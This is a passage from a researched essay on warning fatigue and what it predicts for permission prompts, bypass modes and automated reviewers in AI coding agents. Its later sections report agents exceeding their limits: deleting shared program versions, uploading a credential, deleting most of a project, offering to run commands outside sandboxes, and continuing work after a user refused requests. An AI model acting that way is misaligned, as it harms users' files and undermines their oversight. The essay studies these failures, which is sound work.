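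This suggests that some of the people who cheated had misjudged the benefit of waiting, or at least had been given no reason to see one. But the researchers had invented the delay, which protected nobody. A convincing explanation can make people accept a useless measure as well as a useful one. Egelman and colleagues warn that criminals who sell fake antivirus software exploit this.

### What people did with browser warnings

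Researchers have often used browser warnings to study habituation, because people see the same few designs repeatedly and can dismiss them in a second or two. In *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues showed certificate warnings to 100 people in a laboratory. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports that, on a bank's website, 90% of participants clicked through the warnings in Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7, and 55% clicked through the one in Firefox 3.

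On a university library's website, the rates were 95%, 100% and 60%. People have much more to lose at a bank than at a library, so anyone weighing the risk should have been far more careful at the bank, but the rates for the two sites differed by only 5 to 10 percentage points. Participants also remembered how they had answered earlier warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk had changed. This is consistent with habituation, but also with a mistaken belief that all such warnings mean the same thing.

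Laboratory studies probably exaggerate how often people ignore warnings. When other researchers repeated one such experiment, 46% of participants said they had clicked through the warnings because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

In the spring and early summer of 2013, Akhawe and Felt recorded how people responded to 25.4 million security warnings in their own browsers. The data came from Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share usage statistics. Users clicked through 7.2% of malware warnings in Firefox and 23.2% in Chrome, 9.1% and 18.0% of phishing warnings, and 33.0% and 70.2% of certificate warnings. They therefore heeded most warnings of every type in both browsers, except certificate warnings in Chrome.

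On average, users behaved as if they knew which warnings to take seriously. They were more careful with warnings about malicious software and phishing, nearly all of which were correct, than with certificate warnings, many of which were still false alarms.

The gap in click-through rates between Chrome and Firefox has several possible causes. One is that Firefox remembered an exception once a user had made it, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. If someone leaves one suspicious site and visits a favourite site with a faulty certificate nine times, Firefox records two warnings and a click-through rate of 50%, while Chrome records ten warnings and a rate of 90% for the same behaviour.

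The time people took to respond to a warning gives some idea of how carefully they chose. In Chrome, 47% of those who clicked through a certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who turned back did so within 3.5 seconds. People clicked through the most common certificate error 82% of the time, and about half of them did so in less than 1.7 seconds. For expired certificates, which were less common, the rate was 57%, and half took up to 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as fatigue from frequent warnings.

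Dismissing a warning quickly doesn't prove inattention, because someone who checked a site carefully last month can reasonably dismiss the same warning there in a second today. In Firefox, users unticked the option to remember the exception 21.3% of the time, which suggests that at least some were thinking about the decision and wanted to visit the site without trusting it permanently.

Making a warning harder to dismiss had little effect. Chrome users had to click twice to get past a malware warning and Firefox users only once, yet Chrome users did so more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, and that an extra click or two rarely changes their minds.

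These rates describe browsers from 2013 and are not reliable estimates for today. Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, and the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 37% to 62%.

### Measuring attention directly

People can notice a warning and still ignore it, but researchers have often treated ignoring a warning as proof of not noticing it. *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, lists 11 earlier studies, and in seven of them the researchers inferred habituation without measuring it. In one of the other four, researchers showed people the same message many times in quick succession and then changed its content. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

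Brain imaging shows that people start paying less attention to a warning the second time they see it. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to track changes in brain activity while people looked at warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply at the second viewing and continued to fall after that. Two viewings are too few for anyone to learn from experience that a warning is usually wrong.

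Vance and colleagues extended this to a working week, scanning 15 people and tracking their eye movements on five consecutive days. Each day, participants saw 160 images of warnings mixed with 100 of ordinary software. Half of the warning images always looked the same, while the rest varied in colour, symbol or movement. People's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight and declined more slowly for the warnings that varied.

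Nobody in the scanner had to decide whether to obey a warning, so the researchers also ran a three-week field experiment. They built an app store and asked students to download and rank three of its apps on their own phones every weekday. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these rules and were told that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

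The 102 students in the analysis saw about five warnings a day. For one group the warnings always looked the same, and for the other they kept changing. Both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start. After three weeks, the group with unchanging warnings rejected 55%, and the group with changing warnings rejected 76%.

This is the best evidence in these studies that habituation changes behaviour. The students knew the rules, so ignorance doesn't explain the decline. Students in both groups may have learned that installing a risky app had no bad consequences, and so made a calculated choice to ignore the warnings. But a new colour or animation didn't change the risk or the effort of choosing another app, and changing the appearance still prevented about two-thirds of the decline. The remaining 11 points could come from habituation to the changing warnings, from boredom with the task,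 or from students deciding that the rules didn't matter.

### When nearly every alarm is false

A willing, attentive person can still miss attacks if almost everything they check is harmless. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* describes an experiment in which Sawyer and Hancock asked three groups to identify malicious emails, which made up 20%, 5% or 1% of the messages. According to this review, attackers have the advantage when attacks are rare.

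Part of the reason is that when malicious emails are rare, more of the flags are false alarms, even if the reviewer is just as skilled. Suppose a reviewer flags 90% of malicious emails and 5% of harmless ones. If 200 of 1,000 emails are malicious, the reviewer flags 180 of them and 40 harmless ones, so 82% of the flags are right. If only 10 are malicious, the reviewer flags 9 of them and about 50 harmless ones, so only 15% of the flags are right.

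It is then reasonable to demand stronger evidence before flagging anything. Let *q* be the share of emails that are malicious, *F* the harm done by a false alarm and *M* the harm done by a missed attack. To keep the total harm as low as possible, the reviewer should flag an email only if

*L* > ((1 − *q*) / *q*) · (*F* / *M*)

where *L* is the number of times likelier the email's features are in a malicious message than in a harmless one. If the reviewer treats both mistakes as equally bad, *L* has to exceed 4 when 20% of emails are malicious, 19 when 5% are, and 99 when 1% are.

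The table shows what happens to this hypothetical reviewer. The last column uses a standard detection model, in which the levels of suspicion that harmless and malicious emails raise follow two overlapping bell curves.

| Malicious emails | Share of flags that are right if the reviewer's standard stays the same | Share of attacks caught if the reviewer minimises the number of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
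| 20% | 82% | 84% |
| 5% | 49% | 68% |
| 1% | 15% | 46% |

When 1% of emails are attacks, a reviewer who makes as few mistakes as possible misses more than half of the attacks. Minimising mistakes is the wrong aim if a missed attack does much more harm than a false alarm, but a reviewer who does so is neither careless nor habituated. If a missed attack does 99 times as much harm, the reviewer should require much less evidence to flag an email, which would catch about 93% of attacks and also flag about 7% of harmless emails. Few reviewers know how common attacks are or how much harm they do, and somebody who hasn't seen an attack for months will probably underestimate both.

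Habituation also has more time to develop when attacks are rare, because the reviewer sees hundreds of harmless messages between attacks. In the app store experiment, more than a third of the warnings listed a risky permission, and compliance still fell to 55%. It might well fall further for someone who approves a long series of requests that are nearly always harmless, such as those from an AI agent. Browser warnings about malicious software are different, because most people seldom see them and they are nearly always right.

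### Evidence that separates the three

People's explanations for ignoring a warning are weak evidence of why they did so. Brigham Young University's *Don't Get Hacked! Study Shows People Ignore Online Warnings* (2014) describes an experiment in which students said they cared about security, then clicked through warnings on their own laptops while sorting pictures of Batman. Measurements of their brains' responses to risk predicted their behaviour better than their answers did. People who don't remember seeing a warning may also invent a sensible reason for dismissing it.

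Changing one thing at a time and recording what people do is more reliable. If a measure becomes quicker to follow, or the stakes rise, people who calculate should comply more. People who had misjudged the risk should change their behaviour when they receive accurate information about it, though not always towards more security. In the bank experiment, many people at the lowest risk would have done better to decline the codes. If only the appearance of a warning changes, or people go a few days without seeing it, compliance should rise among those who are habituated and stay the same among the rest. Researchers could also change the text but not the layout, as in the example of the supplier's website, and ask people straight afterwards what it said.

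The remedies differ for the same reasons. The buyer understood the warning and was right to continue, so needs no training. The supplier could renew its certificate, or the company could accept that its staff will dismiss such warnings. When a decision is good for the employee but bad for the employer, the employer has to reduce the effort that security requires or give employees a larger share of the benefit.

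The accountant needs one specific fact about antivirus software. General advice to be careful would probably not help, just as the words "security scan" did not help people who didn't know what the scan was for.

An explanation would come too late for the receptionist, since the students in the app store experiment stopped following the rules even after passing a quiz on them. A warning that changes its appearance would help for a while, and fewer false warnings would probably help for longer. The receptionist may well have read the first few warnings carefully and been right to dismiss them. A habit that starts this way is hard to correct because the person no longer reads the warnings that would show them that dismissing them had become a mistake.

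## What these findings predict when an AI agent's restrictions block a task

Suppose an analyst asks an AI agent to combine 50 monthly spreadsheets into one report and goes to lunch. Two minutes later the agent stops to ask for permission to run a script, and it is still waiting when the analyst comes back. Research on passwords and warnings suggests what the analyst might do next time, and a short calculation shows how carefully the analyst should review such prompts.

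### When a permission prompt is worth reading

Let *q* be the chance that a request is dangerous and *t* the time it takes to review. Let *d* be the detection rate, meaning the share of dangerous requests the user catches, and *H* the harm done by one that gets through. If we apply Herley's condition to a single prompt, reviewing it pays only if

*q* > *t* / (*d* · *H*)

This example assumes that a review takes 10 seconds and that a dangerous action takes the user 10 hours to fix. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about its AI agent for programmers, describes a test in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands overall and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

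| Time per prompt | Dangerous requests caught | Reviewing pays if more than this share is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | All | 1 in 3,600 |
| 10 seconds | 13.6% | 1 in 490 |
| 10 seconds | 5% | 1 in 180 |
| 2 seconds | 13.6% | 1 in 2,450 |
| 2 seconds | 5% | 1 in 900 |

A two-second glance that catches 2.7% of dangerous requests is as good a use of time as a 10-second reading that catches 13.6%. Whether to read on after the glance depends on how much more the other eight seconds catch. Suppose a glance catches 5% and a full reading 13.6%. The extra eight seconds are then worth spending only if more than about 1 request in 390 is dangerous. If the true figure is 1 in 450, reading in full is slightly better than approving without looking, but glancing is better than either. In that case, a user who only glances may be using their time well even though 95% of dangerous requests get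 through.

This result depends on detection rates that people's own habits may have produced. The testers who caught 13.6% of the dangerous requests may already have been only glancing at them. If 10 seconds of careful reading caught half of the dangerous requests, it would be worth the time even if only 1 in 1,800 requests was dangerous. More time doesn't always help, though, because many prompts show a command but not what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to the problem in 31 of the reports.

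The assumed harm matters as much as the detection rate. If a dangerous action would take 1,000 hours to put right, spending 10 seconds reading each prompt, with a 13.6% chance of detecting the danger, saves time on average even when only 1 request in 49,000 is dangerous. If the action would instead take 10 hours to put right, and the user bears one of those hours while colleagues bear nine, the user saves time by reading only when more than 1 request in 49 is dangerous, but the company saves time when more than 1 in 490 is. Between those two rates, it is rational for the user to skip the prompt, even though this leaves the company worse off.

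The calculation explains why someone might sensibly stop reading. The earlier findings on habituation, workarounds and abandoned work lead to six more specific predictions.

### Approval becomes automatic as prompts accumulate

The analyst will probably read the first few prompts and then start approving them without looking. In the app store experiment by Vance and colleagues, students who saw about five warnings a day became much less careful within three weeks, and an agent can make five requests in a few minutes.

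To test the prediction that people review less carefully as prompts accumulate, researchers have to insert dangerous requests at random points and measure the share that people catch. If that share is as high after 100 prompts as after five, the prediction is wrong. A high approval rate would not confirm the prediction, because if 1 request in 490 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.8% of them. Faster answers would not confirm it either, since practice makes people quicker at reading.

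*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a different task, reviewing code that agents have written. It follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the effort they put into comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of code written by humans fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall. They may have learned which agent code they could trust. Showing that they had instead become careless would require checking whether more faulty code got through.

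### Users replace prompts with broad rules or switch them off

Many agents let users create a standing rule that allows, blocks or requires a prompt for a whole class of actions. Some also have a bypass mode, in which the agent acts without any prompts. For a user who has reached their compliance threshold, the quickest way to avoid further prompts is often a single setting that removes them all.

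The decision to keep prompts on should account for delay as well as reading time, because work stops until the user answers. If each prompt delays the analyst by a minute on top of the 10 seconds of reading, then at 13.6% detection the prompts are worth keeping only if more than 1 request in 70 is dangerous. A user could therefore reasonably read every prompt that appears and still prefer to turn prompts off.

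In 80 of the 290 reports of file damage, users had approved actions automatically. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* says that people accept this risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how many users choose bypass mode or how often it causes harm.

A better test would give people the same work with different numbers of prompts. If those who get 200 prompts are no more likely to allow everything than those who get 10, friction is not the reason people allow everything.

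People may also switch off prompts because they have found a better way to supervise. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it goes wrong. If so, their behavior fits the prediction about settings but not the assumption that people who change them have stopped caring. But an interruption can come too late, for instance after the agent has deleted a file.

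### Work moves to a less restricted tool

At the energy company, employees who found the official way of sharing files too slow used email or their own USB drives. In Gartner's survey, most employees with access to company AI tools also used personal ones. If an employer forbids its agent to open customer files, some employees will probably give the files to an agent that the employer doesn't control.

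The less restricted tool can come from the same developer. Michael and Roesner tested several agents in May and June 2026. In ordinary chats, ChatGPT required approval for every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to turn this off or approve actions in advance. In its agent mode, which controlled a remote browser, it opened Gmail without asking. A user tired of the prompts could have moved the task to agent mode without breaking any rule.

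A company could test this prediction by tightening the agent's restrictions for a random half of its teams and recording which other tools all of the teams use. A fall in the agent's use wouldn't by itself show whether people moved the work to other tools. If the teams with tighter restrictions use other tools no more than the rest, the prediction fails for that restriction. A minor restriction may well have no effect, because changing tools takes effort too. The analyst would have to move 50 spreadsheets and explain the task again, which is hardly worth doing to avoid three prompts.

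### Harmless prompts reduce scrutiny of dangerous ones

After approving 40 requests to open spreadsheets, the analyst may approve the agent's first request to delete the originals just as quickly. This would mean that habituation to one kind of message had carried over to another.

Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, found this effect in an online experiment. People who had become used to a frequent non-security notification paid less attention to a security warning they saw only once, and were less likely to obey it. The effect depended on how similar the two messages looked, and the researchers attributed it to this similarity rather than to fatigue. A later article, also titled *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports three more experiments, two of them in the field. Making warnings look different from notifications, or requiring a different response to them, reduced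 the effect.

Permission prompts from one agent usually look alike, so habituation should be strong. The compliance budget account also predicts that users will take less care, since its spillover claim implies that effort spent on harmless prompts leaves less for dangerous ones. The two explanations differ on whether a new design would help. A deletion request with its own colour and layout should get more attention if the problem is similarity, but users who are no longer willing to make the effort will notice the new design and approve the request anyway.

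Both explanations would be doubtful if people who had just approved 100 harmless requests caught as many dangerous ones as people who had approved five.

*The security cost of cheap user interaction* argues that every unnecessary interaction imposes an externality on everyone else who needs the same user's attention. Whoever adds a harmless prompt has little reason to consider this effect. For example, the developer of an email tool may add a confirmation to protect itself from complaints, and the user is then less attentive when the agent asks to delete files.

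### Care survives where the loss is visible and the user's own

Approval fatigue, in which people answer permission prompts less carefully when there are many of them, is likely to affect some requests more than others. Staff at Organisation B protected their own passwords when they could see the danger, and participants in the simulated bank account worked harder to keep money they already had. The analyst is therefore likely to hesitate longer over a request to delete their own only copy of a file than over one to send a customer's details to an outside service.

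Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 76.6% said they checked requests more carefully if the agent asked to change or delete files or gain more powerful access. One interviewee asks the agent for its reason for deleting something and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it personally.

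The prediction fits less well with the 30.8% of respondents who said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, even though the files at work belong to their employer. They may have more to lose at work, such as their job or their colleagues' trust, so the loss could still be partly their own. But if every kind of loss can count as the user's own, no result could contradict the prediction, so a fair test requires deciding beforehand who bears each loss.

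Researchers could test this prediction by inserting two kinds of dangerous request into otherwise ordinary work, one that would destroy the user's own files and one that would expose somebody else's data. If users miss both equally often, the prediction is wrong. The two requests would have to be equally easy to understand, because people may catch deletions just from seeing the word "delete" in the prompt.

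### Some tasks are abandoned

*Authentication Diary Study* (Steves, Chisnell and colleagues, 2014) describes in more detail the US government employees who recorded their logins for a day. One put off small jobs at home, such as sending an email about a new idea, until there was enough work to justify fetching the login token. After hours, such jobs often waited until the next day. Others took notes on paper because opening the laptop meant logging in.

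Users of a restricted agent may likewise save up tasks until they have time to answer prompts, do small jobs by hand, or stop using the agent for certain kinds of work. Giving up on the agent is not always a loss. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees decides whether data is safe to share before using an agent, and doesn't use one for sensitive data. A restriction that leads people to make this choice may be working as intended.

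An agent's logs contain only what people asked it to do, so they can't show the tasks people gave up without asking it. To detect those, employers would have to compare all the work that restricted and unrestricted teams finish, with or without the agent. If both finish the same amount and variety of work in the same time, people are not giving up enough tasks to matter.

### How agents differ from older security measures

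Agents make far more requests of users than most older security measures did. The government employees recorded an average of 23 authentications each in a day, though many left out those at home. Anthropic writes of dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day. Automatic approval, bypass mode and the carry-over from harmless prompts should therefore be more common than the older studies suggest, and appear sooner. Effort may increase less than the number of requests, because approving a request takes one click, while a login may require a long password and a code. People may therefore stop paying attention to prompts before they become unwilling to comply.

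A prompt also stops work that the user hoped to leave unattended. People log in when they are at the computer and about to start something, but the analyst's agent stopped during lunch, when a request that takes 10 seconds to answer can delay the report by an hour. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that having to click every 10 seconds "defeats the point of being faster". These delays should lead more people to use bypass mode, switch to other tools or abandon tasks. They have less effect on habituation, which depends on how many prompts people see, not on how long the agent waits.

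Employees could not usually change the password policy, but individual users can often change an agent's restrictions. They are therefore more likely to use bypass mode and have less reason to move their work elsewhere or give it up. The effect should reverse if an employer locks the settings. Michael and Roesner's findings suggest a comparison that could test these predictions. Users could not switch off ChatGPT's prompts in ordinary chats, but OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had a setting that passed approvals to an automated reviewer. If the predictions are right, frustrated ChatGPT users should more often leave or give up, and frustrated Codex users should more often change the setting.

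This freedom to turn prompts off can also distort the evidence on automatic approval. The people who dislike prompts most will turn them off and drop out of the data, so those who still answer them may be unusually careful. Their detection rate could stay steady even if nearly everyone's attention had declined.

Finally, users have little history from which to judge the harm. Employees at the energy company thought a forbidden practice couldn't be so bad because, as Kirlappos and colleagues put it, they had "done it many times and nothing bad happened". An agent's user can easily reason the same way, but a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. After 500 harmless requests in a row, the danger could still be as high as 1 in 167 at the usual 95% confidence level, and reading the prompts would then be well worth the time even with a 13.6% detection rate. Ruling out a danger of 1 in 490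 takes about 1,470 harmless requests in a row. At 100 prompts a day, the analyst would see that many in three working weeks, but the calculation assumes that the agent and its tasks stay the same and that the analyst would notice any harm.

Developers know more about what goes wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of agent actions that went beyond what the user asked for. One agent misread an instruction and deleted versions of a program from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's login credential to an internal computing cluster. Both agents were trying to help with the task, so users watching for hostile behaviour might not have recognised the danger.

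Agents' lack of a track record can make users either less careful or more careful. Months without visible harm should encourage users to approve requests automatically or turn on bypass mode. Stories about other people's disasters can have the opposite effect, and one interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that reading "horror stories" about agents had led to more caution. Another had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests became familiar. The prediction that users stay careful when the loss would be their own is less well supported here than for passwords, because many users have never seen an agent cause a loss.

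### Who pays for a block, a prompt and a sandbox

The three restrictions below differ in who has to make the effort and when.

| Restriction | Who makes the effort | When | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat block | The user whose task needs the blocked action | Whenever a task needs it | Use another tool, do the work by hand or give up |
| Permission prompt | The user running the agent | At every request | Approve without reading, or switch prompts off |
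| Sandbox | Whoever sets it up, and the user if a task needs something outside it | Mostly before the work starts | Work normally inside it, and treat its edge as a flat block |

A flat block takes effort only from people who need the blocked action, but they bear the full burden each time. For example, Anthropic's automated reviewer is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. A user with a good reason for such an action must leave the mode that uses the reviewer or run the command themselves. A blocked agent may also look for another way to get the same result, so a block can fail even when the user respects it.

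A sandbox needs more work at the start. Anthropic describes it as safe but demanding to maintain, because somebody has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation. Bypass mode requires no upkeep and gives no protection, so if the agent does damage, the user or somebody else has to deal with it later.

Inside a sandbox, it makes sense to read the remaining prompts less carefully. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. If the sandbox limits the damage to 10 minutes of lost work, spending 10 seconds reading each request, with a 13.6% chance of detecting a dangerous one, saves time overall only if more than 1 request in 8 is dangerous. Reading less carefully is risky when a request would let the agent reach something outside the sandbox, because the damage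 could then exceed 10 minutes of lost work.

Suppose a sandbox takes two hours to set up and saves each user 100 prompts a day, or nearly 17 minutes of reading. Someone who sets it up for their own use gets the time back in just over seven working days. If an IT department sets it up for 50 people, those people save about 14 hours on the first day, but the department does the setup and maintenance. Prompts take almost none of the department's time, so it may prefer them even when a sandbox would require much less effort overall.

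## How people treat agent permission prompts in practice

Most of the evidence on how people answer permission prompts comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions on the company's public developer interface. The evidence from 2026 supports the predictions that people review less carefully as prompts accumulate and that many switch prompts off or replace them with broad rules. Good evidence also shows that an outright block can lead people to use another tool. The other three predictions have not been properly tested.

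### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic came closest to testing whether approval becomes automatic. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them it was a coding study. They worked in a test environment, and in each session the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the experiment measured.

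Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). These figures follow from the published counts.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check. Together, they and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer alone. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, where a second check was most needed. The commands that the reviewer allowed may have looked less dangerous to people too.

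A reviewer that blocked everything would score 100% in the table, and Anthropic doesn't report how often this one would have stopped harmless work in the experiment. At the software company Gusto, which uses the reviewer in its daily work, about 10% of sessions included at least one block.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline that fits the prediction. But later prompts can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. Some testers may have brought a habit of approving from their own work, and others may not have recognised the danger or cared about it.

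The size of the decline is also uncertain. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the command at each stage, or whether the timing was random. The overall rate of 13.6% is much closer to 17% than to 5%, so the late group was probably small. Testers who approved everything quickly may also have reached 50 prompts sooner, so the late group may have included more people who were careless from the start.

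Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to justify making the reviewer the default. The testers also had no stake in the machine, since the code and files were not theirs. Laboratory studies of browser warnings probably exaggerated carelessness for a similar reason. Knowing that they were being evaluated could instead have made the testers more careful than usual. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that constant confirmation requests don't keep people safe. But he pointed out that the reviewer still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads.

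Anthropic also studied real work, where users had something to lose. A model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. The agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a live company database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Low stakes are therefore unlikely to be the only reason people approve harmful actions. But users chose their own mode, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, the percentages would differ even if the risk were the same.

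### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. They approve only 61% of the plans it presents. This shows that users are willing to say no, but the difference is weak evidence that they neglect permission prompts. Rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes, whereas most permission prompts are for steps in work the user has already asked for.

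OpenAI's automated reviewer doesn't get tired, yet it approves an even larger share of requests than Anthropic's users do. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer approved about 99% of the requests it reviewed inside OpenAI. In tests with invented cases of overreach, where an agent goes beyond what the user asked for, it refused 90.3%. A reviewer can therefore approve nearly everything in ordinary use and still catch most of the dangerous requests, provided these are rare.

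Refusals are just as hard to interpret. Suppose 1 request in 490 is dangerous and users catch 13.6% of those. They would then refuse a dangerous request about once in 3,600 prompts. If they refuse 3% of all requests, they would refuse 108 in those 3,600 prompts, and 107 of those would be harmless. Users probably refuse most of the harmless ones because the agent is doing the task the wrong way.

Some users may be supervising the agent by interrupting it instead. In Anthropic's data on autonomy, users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and more experienced users did so in about 9%. But some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals, because someone who has turned on automatic approval has no prompts to refuse and can only stop the agent by interrupting it.

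Most of this monitoring seems to be about the quality of the work. The most common reason for interrupting Claude Code was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32%. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, which surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, found that 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A developer watching for misunderstandings could easily miss a harmful command that takes a second to run.

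People who do check may still miss the problem. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected their agents' output, but never obtained the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some than on others. They had misjudged how well their checks worked, and fewer prompts would not necessarily have helped.

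It isn't always clear which requests a careful person should refuse, either. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so an approval that looks careless to one reviewer may seem reasonable to another.

### Who reads the prompts

In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 respondents answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. Some said they looked only at particular details, such as the file the request named (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%).

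Of the respondents, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People gave possible reasons in the 18 interviews. One interviewee read each request and found it exhausting, and another said there was "no way" to go through them all. Someone else said they had three hours to deliver something, so they decided to test whether the agent's output worked without reading any of it.

Refusing a request can also seem pointless. One interviewee turned down several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on with the work. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Under Herley's condition, a refusal that the agent can get around justifies less effort because it prevents less harm.

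Nearly half of these respondents said they read carefully, yet only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command. The two groups were different people doing different work, so the figures aren't contradictory. But people tend to overestimate their own attention, and someone can read a command carefully without understanding what it will do. Salerno and colleagues recruited their participants through professional contacts and online communities, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions.

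Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem to be much more careful with permission prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

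Developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve four of the seven action types without careful review, including destructive commands and access to passwords and other secrets. The researchers suggest that the comparison gives people something concrete to check. They didn't measure how many prompts each developer saw, and they leave to future research whether more prompts lead to less review.

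The prediction that approval becomes automatic therefore has reasonable support. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, and many users say they have become less careful. It is still unknown how much of the decline comes from the number of prompts.

### Broad rules and bypass mode

The evidence that users get rid of prompts is stronger, because it comes from their settings. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions that can do almost anything on the computer) run without a prompt. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule removed most of the protection if these two figures are shares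 of all active users, and about half did if they are shares of the people with rules.

Anthropic also found that 62% of users had turned on bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 62% includes people who clicked "don't ask again" only once, perhaps for a harmless command, so it overstates how many have given up on prompts. The 25% is a share of sessions, so heavy users count for more.

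Trębacz and colleagues describe the same behaviour at OpenAI. Users frustrated by prompts switched to Full Access (Codex's bypass mode) or wrote rules that were far too broad. A "sizable minority" of users inside the company allowed every command that began with "python". One had permanently allowed a command that started a second, unrestricted copy of the agent. These people worked for a company that builds agents, so ignorance of the risk probably doesn't explain all of it.

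Both companies offer an automated reviewer as a solution to too many prompts, so they have a reason to blame friction. Growing trust could produce the same pattern. In Anthropic's autonomy data, newer users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users may have tired of prompts, or learned that the agent rarely did damage. People who disliked the agent would also have left long before their 750th session.

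People don't seem to object to permission prompts in principle. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which people could set standing rules before an agent started work, and they chose "ask" for most of them. In Salerno and colleagues' own survey, 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred a prompt each time. The wish to remove prompts therefore probably comes from having to answer them.

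*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzes 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe possible attacks or weaknesses. Problems with the user's review were a factor in 105 reports (36%). Of those, 80 involved automatic approval (28% of all reports) and 31 involved uninformative prompts (11%); a few involved both. The researchers also blamed the software around the model in 218 reports and the model itself in 168, so the user's approval was often one cause among several.

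Automatic approval was involved in 28% of the reports, and 25% of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, but these similar figures don't show that bypass mode adds hardly any risk. The reports cover 13 or more agents and include weaknesses that never hurt anyone. People who lost files after switching off the prompts themselves may also be too embarrassed to report it.

Some of the reports describe users turning off protections that got in the way of their work. In 41 reports, or 14% of the total, the sandbox did not suit the work. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate tasks, such as running tests, and the agent then offered to rerun the command outside the sandbox. After enough of these offers, users turned the sandbox off. One user of Cursor, another coding agent, disabled its delete protection so that it could delete duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

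The prediction matches what users do, at least among programmers. Friction is the most likely cause, but nobody has yet confirmed this by varying the number of prompts.

### Blocked users who changed tools

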